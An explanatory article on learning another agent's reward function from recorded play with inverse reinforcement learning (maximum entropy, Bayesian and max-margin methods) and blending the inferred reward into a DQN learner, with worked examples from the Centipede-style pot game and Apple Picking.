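# Learning another agent's values from past interactions and acting on them

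## What it means to learn another agent's values from past play

Learning another agent's values from past play is a technique in artificial intelligence. An agent records its encounters with another agent, estimates that agent's values from the record, and uses the estimate to decide how to act. "Values" here means only a reward function, a rule that gives each situation a number for how good it is for the agent. The technique combines reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error from numerical rewards, with ideas from game theory.

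A version of the Centipede game shows the problem. Martina Rossi used it as a test in *Opponent Modelling using Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a master's thesis at the University of Bologna. Two players start with a pot of 2 units of money. At each step, both choose simultaneously to pass or to take. If both pass, the pot grows by 2 and the game continues. If one takes, the game ends, and the taker gets half the pot plus 1 while the other gets the rest. The game lasts at most six steps, and if both players pass at the sixth, they share the final 12 equally.

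Suppose the other player has passed at each of the first five steps. It may want both players to do well, or it may be waiting for the sixth step, where taking pays 7 and sharing pays 6. The two kinds of player have behaved the same way so far, but they call for different replies. Taking at the fifth step is better against a player who will take at the sixth, because it pays 6 and waiting leaves only 5, but it earns less than waiting against a player who always passes.

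The learner is the agent that studies another, called the observed agent. The interaction history is the stored record of states and actions from past encounters. Much of the literature calls the observed agent the "opponent" or "adversary" even when the two agents are partners. *Autonomous Agents Modelling Other Agents* (Albrecht and Stone, 2017), a survey of the field, traces this habit to early work on competitive games such as chess.

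### Rewards, policies and games

A state is a description of the situation at one moment. In the pot game it consists of the step number, each player's last action and the size of the pot. An action is a move open to the agent in that state, and a policy is a rule that assigns actions, or probabilities of actions, to states. After each action the agent receives a reward, and it tries to maximise the discounted sum of its rewards over time:

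r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1 and makes later rewards count for less. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 10 that arrives two steps from now counts as 8.1.

Q-learning, which Christopher Watkins proposed in 1989, is a way to find a good policy without knowing the rules of the environment. The agent keeps an estimate Q of the long-run reward from each action in each state, and corrects it after every move:

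new Q = old Q + step size × (reward + γ × best Q in the next state − old Q)

The agent then mostly picks the action with the highest Q-value, with an occasional random move to keep exploring. Most tasks have too many states to store Q-values in a table. A deep Q-network (DQN) replaces the table with a neural network, which can also estimate Q-values for states the agent has never visited.

With more than one agent, the setting becomes a Markov game, in which the next state and every player's reward depend on all players' actions. A Nash equilibrium is a set of policies, one for each player, where no player can gain by changing only its own policy. An equilibrium can be bad for everybody, as in the Prisoner's Dilemma. In the payoffs below, the learner's comes first.

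| | Observed agent cooperates | Observed agent defects |
|---|---|---|
| Learner cooperates | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| Learner defects | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

Each player gets a higher payoff by defecting than by cooperating, whatever the other does. So two players who each look after their own payoff both defect, and each gets 1 instead of 3. This kind of conflict between individual and collective interest is called a social dilemma. In games with many steps, cooperation is a property of a whole policy rather than a single move. *Self-Referenced Social Preferences* (Mohamed, Kotamreddy and Jose, 2026) defines a sequential social dilemma as a Markov game in which individually best policies leave everyone worse off than a cooperative joint policy would, but a lone defector could exploit that joint policy.

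The payoffs in the table may not be what the players care about. For example, a player might value the other's payoff as much as its own. To this player, mutual cooperation is worth 6, mutual defection 2, and either mixed outcome 4. Cooperating is then the better move whatever the other does, so this player no longer faces a dilemma. A learner therefore can't tell from the rules of a game alone what the observed agent will do or what would please it. It also needs the agent's reward function, which nobody can observe directly outside a simulation. Mohamed and colleagues note that cars from rival manufacturers have no reason to report their objectives to one another.

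### From behaviour back to reward

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) looks for a reward that explains observed behaviour, whereas reinforcement learning looks for behaviour that suits a given reward. Stuart Russell posed the problem in 1998, in a definition that Rossi quotes. The task is to "determine the reward function that the agent is optimizing", given measurements of the agent's behaviour over time in varied circumstances, measurements of its sensory inputs, and a model of the physical environment, including the agent's body. In the pot game, these inputs are the moves of many past games, what each player could see when it moved, and the rules.

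If we assume an agent is optimizing, we can infer that its actions served its ends. That inference fails if the agent makes mistakes or is still learning to play. The maximum entropy algorithm that Rossi's learner uses is one attempt to allow for imperfect play.

Two years after Russell's definition, Ng and Russell gave two purposes for IRL in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000): to acquire a skill from someone who has it, and to find out what reward a natural system is optimising. Studying a fellow player is closer to the second, since the observed agent is playing its own game and may not be good at it. The field calls each recorded run of the agent's behaviour a demonstration, whether or not the agent meant to teach.

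Instead of inferring a reward, a learner can copy the behaviour it observes, which is called behavioural cloning. The learner treats the record as a set of examples, each pairing a state with the action taken, and fits a policy to them by supervised learning. This needs no theory of what the observed agent wants. However, it gives little guidance in states that the record does not cover, and one small mistake may lead the learner into such a state. Stanford's lecture notes *Imitation learning* describe a fix in which the learner runs the copied policy, asks the expert what it would have done at each point, adds the answers to the data and retrains. This requires an expert who is willing to answer, so a learner that has only the record of a game against a stranger cannot use it.

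A learned reward should transfer to new situations better than a copied policy. The Gradient's *Learning from humans*, an introduction to IRL, quotes Ng and Russell's reason, which is that the reward function is "the most succinct, robust, and transferable definition of the task". Suppose the pot game grows from six steps to ten. A clone of a player who always took at the sixth step will keep taking at the sixth step, because that is what the examples contain. A learner that has inferred "this player wants as much money as it can get" can work out what the player would do in the longer game. Against a partner who keeps passing, the player would wait until the tenth step.

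This advantage holds only if the learner also has a model of the new game and a way to plan in it, because the reward provides neither. The estimated reward must also capture the actual reason for the player's past choices. If the learner had concluded that the player simply likes the number six, that reward would fit the old record just as well but would fail in the longer game in the same way as the clone.

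### Other ways of modelling the other player

Inferring rewards is one branch of a larger field called opponent modelling. In their survey of the field, Albrecht and Stone define a model of another agent as a function that takes part of the interaction history and returns a prediction about that agent, such as its next action, type or goal. They distinguish seven main families of method. The oldest example of such a model is fictitious play, from 1951, in which each player predicts that the other will choose actions in the same proportions as it has so far.

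| Method | What the model predicts | A typical weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Policy reconstruction | Probabilities of actions, fitted to observed moves | May need many observations |
| Type-based reasoning | Probabilities of actions, from a list of known types | Goes wrong if no type on the list fits |
| Classification | A label or a number, such as "aggressive" | Hard to update during play |
| Plan recognition | The agent's goal and, in part, its next actions | Someone must write the library of plans |
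| Recursive reasoning | The next action, by simulating "I think that you think" | Costly, and assumes a rational agent |
| Graphical models | Probabilities of actions, from a diagram of beliefs and preferences | Scales poorly to long sequences of decisions |
| Group modelling | The joint action, goal or plan of a team | Members' choices depend on one another |

In this scheme, reward inference is a form of policy reconstruction called utility reconstruction. Other forms, such as counting how often an action follows a given situation, leave out the modelled agent's preferences, and Albrecht and Stone point out that this makes it hard to generalise from observed actions. Once the modelling agent has estimated the other agent's utility, it can predict that agent's actions by finding those that maximise this utility. This requires assuming that the other agent is rational, which counting past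 moves does not.

Some recent systems adapt to the other player without estimating its rewards. In *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, Weis, Wołczyk and Nasser (2026) trained sequence models, the type of network behind language models, against a varied population of players. The agents learned to adapt to each player they met within a single episode, and they came to cooperate. This may be enough if the goal is only to respond well to a particular player in a particular game. But it produces no explicit description of the other player's values that a person could inspect or the learner could use in a different task.

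Mohamed and colleagues take another approach, in which each agent learns a model of its own reward and uses it to estimate how much reward it would have received in the others' place. If all agents have the same reward function, this can recover the others' rewards, even when the others act poorly. It cannot do so when their reward functions differ, which is the case IRL is meant for. In one experiment, two of five agents valued an apple at 2 and the rest at 1, and each agent could only assign its own value to the others' apples.

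### Record, infer, blend, act

The method that Rossi built has four steps. The learner plays, and it records the observed agent's runs through the game in a store of demonstrations. From these it infers a reward function, in the form of weights θ on features of the state; in the pot game the features are simply the four numbers that describe the state. It then blends this inferred reward with the environment reward, the one that it receives from the task itself:

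total reward = environment reward + β × inferred reward

Finally, the learner acts using a DQN that learns from the total as it would from any other reward. As new games come in, the learner replaces the old demonstrations and repeats the inference.

Rossi points out that this design keeps the learning rule unchanged and accounts for the observed agent only through the reward, whereas many methods change the learning rule itself. The blending weight β sets the strength and direction of the observed agent's influence. This makes it easy to replace the inference algorithm or the learner with a better one. However, any error in the inferred reward also enters the learner's objective, and the DQN will optimize for it just as it does for the rest of the reward.

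*Learning Rewards in Strategic Games* (2026) emphasises that an agent's behaviour in a game depends on the other players' behaviour as well as on its own reward. This complicates the recording step, because the record partly reflects the learner's own behaviour.

### Adopting, serving, exploiting

After estimating another agent's values, a learner still has to decide what to do with the estimate. It can adopt those values, taking the inferred reward as its own goal, as an apprentice does. *Interactive Inverse Reinforcement Learning of Interaction Scenarios via Bi-level Optimization* (2026) describes a test in which two units in the video game StarCraft fight a stronger enemy together. One unit knows the true reward and the best joint strategy. The other has to infer its partner's strategy and learn to fight alongside it. Because both units have the same reward, the second unit can cooperate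 just by adopting its partner's goal.

Serving another agent's values is different from adopting them, though the difference is easy to miss when the agents' goals coincide. If the observed agent loves apples, a learner that adopts its values wants apples too and becomes a rival for them, while a learner that serves its values wants the observed agent to get the apples. The blended sum above can produce either result, depending on whether the learner applies the inferred weights to its own situation or to the other agent's. Amin, Jiang and Singh (2017) study a clear case of service, in which an agent performs a sequence of tasks on a human's behalf. The human demonstrates the right behaviour whenever the agent's choice is an unwelcome surprise, and the agent tries to keep the number of surprises small.

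The learner can also exploit what it has found out, as game-playing programs have long done. Albrecht and Stone recount that early chess programs planned against a flawless opponent, and that researchers then noticed that real players have weaknesses and that a program with information about them could do better. In Rossi's design, exploitation means a negative β, so that the observed agent's gain counts as the learner's loss. But harming the other agent reliably benefits the learner only where one player's loss is the other's gain. In the pot game, a taker always ends up exactly 2 ahead, whichever step it chooses. If the inferred reward were the other player's money and the partner always passed, any β below −1 would make the learner take 2 at once, when waiting would have brought it 7.

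Adopting and serving are the uses that connect this work with value alignment, the problem of making an AI system's behaviour serve the values of the people it affects. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Russell and colleagues, 2016) describes the aim as building a system whose actions help maximise value for the humans around it. It formalises this as a game in which a robot and a human are both rewarded according to the human's reward function, which the robot does not initially know. A learner that infers a player's reward and then helps the player obtain it does this on a small scale. This is why people concerned with AI safety took an interest in IRL. Owain Evans and a co-author, writing on the Alignment Forum, name Russell as the most notable proponent of using it to learn human values.

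The learner recovers only one player's goal in one game, and a person who plays for money in the pot game has revealed very little about what they would want from a doctor or a government. People also disagree about values. Rossi cites the philosopher Iason Gabriel, who sets out several meanings of a "beneficial" machine, including one that satisfies as many people as possible and one that follows some notion of fairness or kindness. A learner cannot choose between these meanings from a single player's moves. It could read one player's wishes perfectly and serve them by helping that player strip a shared orchard, and everyone else who depended on the apples would have good reason to call it misaligned.

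## Estimating the other agent's rewards from a record of play

Rossi's learner uses maximum entropy inverse reinforcement learning to turn recorded games into a reward function. Ziebart, Maas and colleagues introduced this algorithm in a 2008 paper of the same name, and designed it to work out what taxi drivers want from a route. The algorithm takes a set of demonstrations, a list of numerical features that describe each state, and the transition probabilities, which give the chance that an action in one state leads to each possible next state. It returns a set of weights θ, one for each feature.

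The reward of a state is the weighted sum of its features. If a state has the features 3 and 1, and the weights are 2 and −5, its reward is 3 × 2 − 1 × 5 = 1. Adding up each feature over all the states in a run gives the run's feature counts, f. The reward of the run is θ · f, the sum of each count times its weight in θ.

This form limits what the learner can find out because, as Rossi notes, the method can recover a reward only if some combination of the chosen features expresses it. In the pot game, one feature is the step number. A positive weight on it makes each step better than the one before, and a negative weight makes each step worse, so no weight on it can express a preference for the fifth step in particular.

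### A probability for every possible run

In an earlier approach from 2004, Pieter Abbeel and Andrew Ng looked for a policy whose expected feature counts equal the average counts in the demonstrations. Because the reward is a weighted sum of those counts, a learner following such a policy gets the same reward as the observed agent, without needing to know the agent's true weights.

However, many different patterns of behaviour have the same average counts. Suppose a game has two rounds, a player can share or grab in each, and the record shows an average of one share per game. The player may have shared exactly once in every game, or twice in half of the games and never in the other half.

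Ziebart and colleagues make this choice using the principle of maximum entropy, which the physicist E. T. Jaynes proposed in 1957. Entropy measures how spread out a probability distribution is. Under this principle, we pick the most spread-out distribution that fits the data, because any other would add preferences that the data do not require. In the two-round game, this gives each of the four possible sequences a probability of one quarter. Gleave and Toyer (2022) mention a second justification in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. If an adversary could choose the true distribution from all those that fit the data, the maximum entropy distribution would minimize the learner's expected prediction error, measured as log loss.

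When each action has a certain outcome, the principle leads to this formula:

probability of a run = exp(θ · f) / Z

Runs with equal rewards are equally likely, and a run with one more unit of reward is e ≈ 2.72 times as likely. The observed agent can therefore make mistakes, but it makes mistakes that lose a lot of reward less often than mistakes that lose a little. Z is the sum of exp(θ · f) over every run the game allows, including those the agent never took. Dividing by Z makes the probabilities add up to 1.

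### Fitting the weights

The learner now looks for the weights that make the recorded runs most probable. It maximises the log-likelihood, which is the sum of the logarithms of the recorded runs' probabilities:

L(θ) = Σ log P(demonstration | θ)

Raising the weight on a feature makes the recorded runs that contain it more probable. It also raises Z, because other possible runs contain the feature too. The gradient, which gives the direction in which the weights should move, balances the two effects. Averaged over the demonstrations, it is:

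gradient = observed feature counts − expected feature counts

The expected counts are those the model predicts with its current weights. If the agent shared more often than the model predicts, the weight on sharing goes up. When the gradient is zero, the model's counts match those in the record, so the fitted policy has the same guarantee as in Abbeel and Ng's approach.

Computing the expected counts by listing every possible run would take far too long. Two choices at each of 30 steps give more than a billion runs. Ziebart and colleagues avoid this with two passes through the game.

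The backward pass starts at the end of the game, where every state gets the number 1, and works towards the beginning. For each action a in a state s, it computes

Z(s, a) = exp(reward of s) × Σ P(s′ | s, a) × Z(s′)

where the sum runs over the possible next states s′. Adding up Z(s, a) over the actions gives Z(s), and the probability of an action is its share of that total, Z(s, a) / Z(s).

The forward pass uses these action probabilities to predict how often the agent visits each state. It begins with the probability D₀(s) that the game starts in state s, and moves forward one step at a time:

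Dₜ₊₁(s′) = Σ Dₜ(s) × P(a | s) × P(s′ | s, a)

The sum is over all states s and actions a. Adding D over the time steps gives the expected number of visits to each state, and multiplying these by the states' features gives the expected feature counts.

The whole algorithm is then a loop:

1. Compute the average feature counts in the demonstrations and choose some starting weights.
2. Run the backward pass to get the action probabilities.
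3. Run the forward pass to get the expected state visits.
4. Subtract the expected feature counts from the observed ones.
5. Move the weights a small step in the direction of the difference.
6. Repeat from step 2 until the difference is close to zero or stops shrinking.

If actions have certain outcomes, the log-likelihood has no false peaks where the search could get stuck.

### Why the value iteration has to be soft

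Value iteration is a standard way to solve a game whose rewards and rules we know. It works backwards from the end and gives each state the value of its best action. The backward pass does nearly the same thing. Taking logarithms, and writing V(s) for log Z(s) and Q(s, a) for log Z(s, a), we get

V(s) = log Σ exp Q(s, a)

with the sum over the actions. This is a "soft" maximum. It lies close to the largest Q-value when one action is much better than the others, but it also counts the alternatives. Two actions worth 5 each give a soft value of 5.69. The matching policy picks each action with probability exp(Q(s, a) − V(s)), so every action keeps some chance.

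In Rossi's summary of the algorithm, this step finds the optimal policy "using value iteration", without the word "soft". Taken literally, that would break the method. An optimal policy always picks the best action, so a single mistake by the observed agent would have probability zero under the model. The expected feature counts would also jump between extremes as the weights changed, and in general they could not match the record of a player whose choices vary.

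### Forty games out of fifty

For example, a player in a one-move game can either share or grab. Over 50 games, it shares 40 times and grabs 10 times. The only feature is 1 for sharing and 0 for grabbing, so θ is the reward for sharing minus the reward for grabbing.

The observed feature count is 40/50 = 0.8. The model predicts exp(θ) / (exp(θ) + 1). If the learner starts at θ = 0 and adds the full gradient each time, the first rounds go like this:

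| Round | θ | Predicted share of sharing | Gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| 2 | 0.30 | 0.57 | 0.23 |
| 3 | 0.53 | 0.63 | 0.17 |
| 4 | 0.70 | 0.67 | 0.13 |
| Limit | 1.39 | 0.80 | 0 |

The loop settles where sharing is four times as probable as grabbing, so exp(θ) = 4 and θ = ln 4, about 1.39. With plain value iteration, θ would keep oscillating around zero instead of converging, because the model would predict sharing in every game when θ is positive, giving a gradient of −0.2, and in no game when θ is negative, giving a gradient of 0.8.

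The example also shows why Z must cover all possible runs. Rossi's thesis takes this sum over the demonstrations alone when expanding the log-likelihood. With our record, Z would then contain 40 copies of the sharing run and 10 of the grabbing run, and the best fit would be θ = 0. The learner would conclude that a player who shares four times out of five doesn't care either way. Counting each distinct run once fixes this case but not that of a player who always shares. Z would then contain only the sharing run, which would have probability 1 whatever the weights, so the learner could infer nothing. The thesis's final gradient sums over all states, as in the original paper, so the error affects the derivation but not the listed algorithm.

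#### The missing scale

The figure of 1.39 depends on an assumption about how reliably the player picks what it prefers. We can make this assumption explicit by adding a rationality parameter λ, so that the probability of a run is proportional to exp(λ × reward). The formula of Ziebart and colleagues amounts to setting λ = 1. The record determines only the product, λ × θ = ln 4. If λ is 2, the player is more reliable, and a difference of 0.69 explains the same 40 games. The learner therefore can't distinguish a careful player with mild preferences from a careless player with strong ones.

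This doesn't matter for predicting the same player in the same game, because only the product affects the predictions. Gleave and Toyer count scale among the differences that we can ignore because they never change the optimal policy. That holds when the inferred reward is used alone, but Rossi's learner adds it to the environment reward, so doubling the inferred reward doubles its influence.

If a player shares in all 50 games, even the product cannot be estimated. The observed rate of sharing is 1, while the model's prediction stays below 1 for any finite θ. The gradient is therefore always positive, and the weight grows for as long as the loop runs. If the learner stops once the gradient falls below 0.01, the estimated difference is about 4.6; with a threshold of 0.001, it is 6.9. The record of play is the same in both cases, so the stopping rule determines the scale. In a game with several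 moves, this can happen to any weight whose feature the observed agent always seeks or always avoids.

One remedy is to penalise large weights. Ziebart and colleagues note that allowing for uncertainty in the observed counts amounts to adding such a penalty, which is larger for features whose counts are less certain. In their experiments they used an update rule with a similar effect. The penalty keeps the estimated weights finite, but their scale then depends on the penalty strength chosen.

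### When actions have uncertain outcomes

So far we have assumed that each action has only one possible result. When results are random, the probability of a run should depend on both the agent's choices and chance, and it becomes too hard to calculate exactly. Ziebart and colleagues (2008) approximate this probability by multiplying exp(θ · f) by the probabilities of the random outcomes along the run. They justify this by assuming that randomness has a limited effect on behaviour. In *Revisiting Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Snoswell, Singh and Ye (2020) describe this derivation as heuristic and offer another, which minimises the distance between two distributions instead of maximising an entropy.

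The approximation makes the modelled agent gamble too often. Suppose that a safe action pays 2, that a risky action pays 4 or 0 with equal chances, and that the reward equals the money. Both actions pay 2 on average, but the backward pass gives the safe action e² ≈ 7.4 and the risky one (e⁴ + e⁰)/2 ≈ 27.8, so the model predicts that the player gambles 79% of the time. Gleave and Toyer explain that the modelled agent acts as if it could choose a lucky outcome in exchange for a reward penalty of −log p, where p is that outcome's probability.

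This distorts the inferred reward as well as the prediction. Suppose a player picks each action half of the time. In this model, any non-zero weight on money makes the risky action more likely than the safe one, so the best fit is a weight of zero. The learner would conclude that the player doesn't care about money, when the player may want it badly and be indifferent between two equally good bets.

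Ziebart and others corrected this in 2010 with maximum causal entropy IRL. The entropy of a whole run has two parts, one from the agent's choices and one from the environment's randomness. Maximising their sum favours actions with uncertain results. Causal entropy keeps only the first part. It adds up, over time, how uncertain each action is given what the agent knows when it acts, with later steps discounted if the rewards are. The change in the algorithm is small:

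- The 2008 version computes Q(s, a) = reward + log Σ P(s′ | s, a) exp V(s′).
- The causal version computes Q(s, a) = reward + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) V(s′).

The causal version takes an ordinary average over outcomes and still uses the soft maximum, but only over the agent's choices. In the gambling example, both actions now have a Q-value of 2, so the model predicts an even split. It would predict the same split for any weight on money, so the learner correctly infers nothing about that weight from this choice. The two versions make the same predictions when outcomes are certain.

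The distinction matters in games without dice. In the pot game, neither player knows, when it moves, whether the other will pass or take. To the observed player, the next state is random, with probabilities that depend on the learner's policy. A learner that uses the 2008 version may underestimate or overestimate how much a player who passes despite the risk cares about money, depending on which move has the more uncertain result.

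### Keeping a range of possible rewards

Maximum entropy IRL returns a single set of weights. A player who shares in 4 games out of 5 gets the same estimate, 1.39, as one who shares in 40 out of 50, although the shorter record could easily be luck.

Bayesian IRL, which Ramachandran and Amir, in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, introduced in 2007, returns a probability distribution over reward functions. It starts from a prior, which states how plausible each reward is before the learner has seen any play, and multiplies it by the probability of the record under that reward:

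P(reward | record) ∝ P(record | reward) × P(reward)

The result is the posterior. With a flat prior on θ and λ = 1, 95% of the posterior after the 50 games lies between about 0.75 and 2.17, so the learner can be confident that the player prefers sharing, but not about how strongly. After the 5 games, the 95% range is about −0.4 to 5.1, so the player might still prefer to grab.

For a player who always shares, the prior has to make enormous differences in reward improbable. A flat prior doesn't help because it treats them as just as plausible as modest ones. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning as the Algorithmic Basis for Theory of Mind*, a survey, suggests Gaussian or Laplacian priors where rewards have a simple structure, and a Beta prior for planning problems in which a few states have high rewards and most have low or negative ones. The choice of prior determines the estimate when the record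 is short or one-sided, but has little effect when the record is long and mixed.

For games with several moves, the probability of the record comes from a different model of choice. Brown, Coleman and colleagues (2020), in *Safe Imitation Learning via Fast Bayesian Reward Inference from Preferences*, give it as

P(a | s) ∝ exp(λ × Q*(s, a))

where Q* is the long-run reward from taking the action and playing perfectly afterwards. The agent may slip at each step, but the formula values each action as if no slips will follow. The maximum entropy model compares whole runs instead. Ziebart and colleagues illustrate the difference with three equally good routes from A to B, two of which share their first stretch of road. Their model gives each route one third. The step-by-step model splits the probability evenly at the first junction, so the separate route gets one half and the other two get a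 quarter each.

They count this as a fault of the step-by-step model, since equally good routes should be equally likely. That seems sensible for predicting routes, but the step-by-step model may well be more accurate for a player who decides one move at a time and doesn't count the ways the game could continue. The learner can't tell from the record alone which kind of player it is watching, and it can infer different rewards from the same moves depending on which model it uses.

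The posterior rarely has a formula in games with many states, so the usual method is to draw samples from it. The learner proposes a change to the reward, checks how well the new reward explains the record, and accepts or rejects the change by a rule that favours better explanations. Each check normally requires solving the game again, which makes the method slow. *Walking the Values in Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) presents a sampler that needs much simpler calculations at each step and scales better than PolicyWalk, the earlier method.

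A learner can act on its uncertainty about the other agent's rewards. Brown and colleagues use samples from the posterior to compute a lower bound, at a chosen level of confidence, on how well a policy will do under the demonstrator's true reward. A learner trying to help its partner could use such a bound to reject plans that would go badly under some of the plausible rewards. But the bound depends on the model of how the demonstrator chooses. If λ is wrong, or the demonstrator doesn't choose in the assumed way, more data will narrow the posterior without correcting it.

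### Looking for the widest margin

The oldest family of methods treats the observed behaviour as optimal and looks for the reward that makes it stand out most. Ng and Russell's version from 2000 maximises the gap in value between the action the agent chose and the alternatives, with a penalty on large rewards. Suresh, in *A Primer on Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, sets out the version by Abbeel and Ng, which compares whole policies. It finds the weights θ and the largest margin m such that

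θ · (observed counts) ≥ θ · (counts of policy i) + m

for every policy i found so far, with the length of θ capped at 1. The learner then computes the best policy for these weights, adds it to the list and solves the problem again.

This works well if our player shares in all 50 games. The learner compares the record with a policy of always grabbing, and the margin between them is widest when θ is 1, its largest allowed value. The best policy for that weight is always to share, which matches the record. The cap fixes the scale, so the estimate is finite, but it would be 1 whether the record had 5 games or 500.

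If the other agent shared in 40 of 50 games, a positive θ makes always sharing better than the recorded play, and a negative θ makes always grabbing better. Only θ = 0 avoids both, with a margin of zero. The algorithm can still reproduce the behaviour by mixing the two policies, sharing with probability 0.8, but it doesn't recover the preference the learner was looking for.

The table gives the estimated difference in reward between sharing and grabbing for three records. The Bayesian rows show the most probable value, assuming λ = 1 and a Gaussian prior centred on zero.

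| Method | 4 of 5 shared | 40 of 50 shared | 50 of 50 shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum entropy, no penalty | 1.39 | 1.39 | No finite value |
| Bayesian, prior with standard deviation 1 | 0.68 | 1.24 | 2.82 |
| Bayesian, prior with standard deviation 10 | 1.37 | 1.38 | 6.6 |
| Maximum margin, θ capped at 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

A later variant, maximum margin planning, tolerates some mistakes. In the form that Oh gives in lecture slides on robot learning, each demonstration may fall short of the required margin, and the learner incurs a penalty for the shortfall, called slack. This recovers the direction of the preference in our example. But if a wrong choice counts as an error of 1 and the penalty on slack is large enough, the estimate is 1 whether 40 or 30 of the 50 games were shared, because it depends only on which choice was more common. Ziebart and colleagues object that the method works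 poorly whenever no single reward makes the behaviour both optimal and clearly better than the alternatives, which happens often with imperfect agents or incomplete features.

They compared the approaches on GPS records from 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh, covering more than 100,000 miles over 12 weeks. The road network had over 300,000 states, and 22 features described the types of road and turn on a route. To save time, they computed Z over a fixed class of reasonably good routes instead of all possible ones. They fitted one set of weights for all the drivers on a fifth of the usable trips, then predicted the routes of the other 7,403 trips from their start and end points.

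| Model | Average distance shared with the real route | Trips predicted at least 90% correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Fastest route | 72.4% | 43.1% |
| Maximum margin planning | 75.3% | 46.6% |
| Step-by-step model, cheapest route | 77.7% | 50.8% |
| Maximum entropy | 78.8% | 53.0% |

Maximum entropy predicted the drivers' routes best, and the differences were statistically significant. But it led the step-by-step model by only about one percentage point of distance, and that model was tested with a single set of weights rather than the posterior a Bayesian learner would keep. Nobody knew the drivers' true rewards, so the test could not show whether any of the models had found them.

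## Using the estimated rewards to guide the learner

Rossi's full blending rule has a second weight, α, on the environment reward:

total reward = α × environment reward + β × inferred reward

Multiplying α and β by the same positive number doesn't change which policy is best, so only their ratio matters, and Rossi keeps α at 1. The learner ignores the observed agent when β = 0, and would pursue only the inferred reward if α were 0. Rossi aims for something in between, where the learner still pursues its own reward and the inferred reward only biases it.

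Rossi calls the inferred part an intrinsic reward, after the psychologists' term for motivation that doesn't depend on an outside result. Researchers had already used intrinsic rewards for other purposes, such as encouraging an agent to explore by rewarding it for reaching states it failed to predict. Only the reward changes, so she could take her DQN from a standard software library.

### One move in two buffers

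The learner stores experience in two buffers. The DQN learns from the replay buffer, which holds single moves with their rewards. The IRL algorithm works on the demonstration buffer, which holds whole games played by the observed agent, without rewards.

Suppose the pot game is at step 5, the pot holds 10, and both players pass. A component called the collector sends both actions to the game and gets back the new state, which records that it is step 6, both players passed, and the pot holds 12. The environment reward is 0 because nobody has taken any money yet. If the current weights are 0.1 on the size of the pot and 0 on everything else, the new state has an inferred reward of 1.2. With β = 2, the total reward is 0 + 2 × 1.2 = 2.4.

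The collector puts the old state, the learner's action, the new state and the total of 2.4 in the replay buffer. The old state, the partner's action and the new state go into the demonstration buffer as part of the current game.

At each training step, the DQN draws 64 moves at random from the replay buffer and uses them to update its Q-values. The IRL algorithm runs much less often. In the pot game, the demonstration buffer holds 50 games, and Rossi recomputes the weights only after all 50 have been replaced.

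This schedule saves time, but it leaves old estimates in the replay buffer because the collector computes each total when it stores the move. The buffer holds 100,000 moves, and a training run of 5,000 pot games produces at most 30,000, so the buffer never discards any. The DQN keeps learning from totals computed with the earliest and least reliable weights. Recomputing the total whenever the DQN draws a move would avoid this.

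### How large β has to be

Suppose the partner is going to pass at the sixth and last step of the pot game. For simplicity, assume the inferred reward is exactly the partner's payoff.

| Learner's action | Learner's payoff | Partner's payoff | Total reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass | 6 | 6 | 6 + 6β |
| Take | 7 | 5 | 7 + 5β |

Passing is better when 6 + 6β > 7 + 5β, which means β > 1. This threshold is the learner's loss from passing divided by the partner's gain. The best choice changes abruptly there, so a learner should always take at β = 0.99 and always pass at β = 1.01.

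As we saw, a record of play can't determine the scale of the inferred reward, so the reward may be proportional to the partner's payoff but not equal to it. If it is a fifth of the payoff, β has to exceed 5 before the learner passes. If it is twice the payoff, β only has to exceed 0.5.

This can make the learner treat partners differently even when they want the money equally. Because maximum entropy IRL sets λ to 1, it estimates the rewards of a more careful partner with λ = 2 at twice their true size. At β = 0.7, the learner would pass with the careful partner but take from a partner with λ = 1.

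When the IRL loop stops can also affect the scale. Rossi ran it for 100 rounds in the pot game but only 50 in a larger game, to save time. A value of β that works in one game is therefore a poor guide to the right value in another, and Rossi had to find it by trial and error in each.

### A constant that changes behaviour

Adding the same number to the inferred reward of every state is harmless if all games have the same number of steps, since every run then gains the same amount. But if games vary in length, a positive number favours long games and a negative one favours short games.

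Rossi's larger game, Apple Picking, shows the effect. Two agents move around a 4 × 4 grid with six apples. Each apple is worth 10, and each move onto an empty cell has a penalty of 0.1, to encourage the agents to hurry. The game ends when the apples are gone or after 100 actions. Suppose the inferred reward includes a bonus of 0.04 in every state. At β = 2.5 this adds 2.5 × 0.04 = 0.1 per step, which cancels the penalty, so wandering no longer lowers the reward. Rossi suspects this kind of cancellation happened in runs where her learner never settled on a route that finished the game.

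Discounting still gives the learner an incentive to hurry. With Rossi's discount factor of 0.99, reaching an apple one step later reduces its discounted reward by about 0.1. If the bonus is a little over 0.08, it outweighs this incentive as well. The learner then does best to leave the last apple and walk around until time has almost run out.

A negative β reverses the effect. In the pot game, each extra round of passing raises the taker's payoff by 1. If the inferred reward includes a constant of 0.5, then at β = −2.5 each extra step adds a penalty of 1.25 for the learner. The learner should therefore take 2 at the first step, even if its partner would have let it wait for 7. The constant has nothing to do with what the partner wants, although the resulting behavior looks hostile.

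The IRL algorithm may be unable to rule out such a constant. If all the runs it considers have the same length, adding a constant multiplies exp(θ · f) for every run, and their sum Z, by the same factor. The probabilities stay the same, so the record fits equally well with or without the constant. A designer could subtract a constant so that some ordinary state has zero reward, but would then have to judge which state the observed agent is neutral about.

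### The problem of viewpoint

IRL estimates how good a state is for the observed agent. To use this estimate, the learner has to decide whose position to put into it.

In Apple Picking, the two agents start in opposite corners, and each has three apples closer to it. Rossi's scripted partner collects only the three on its side, so the IRL algorithm may infer that the partner likes to be in certain cells of that half.

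Rossi tried two ways of applying such an estimate. In one, the learner rotates the grid by 180 degrees before looking up the reward, so that its own corner takes the place of the partner's and it values the cells on its own side as the partner values those on the other side. A positive β makes the learner adopt the partner's values by encouraging it to collect its own three apples and leave the rest.

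In the other version, the learner doesn't rotate the grid. It looks up its own position as if the partner were standing there, so the cells with high rewards are the ones the partner wants for itself. A positive β now draws the learner towards the partner's apples, which leads to competition, and a negative β keeps it away from them, which leads to sharing. These effects are reversed when the learner rotates the grid.

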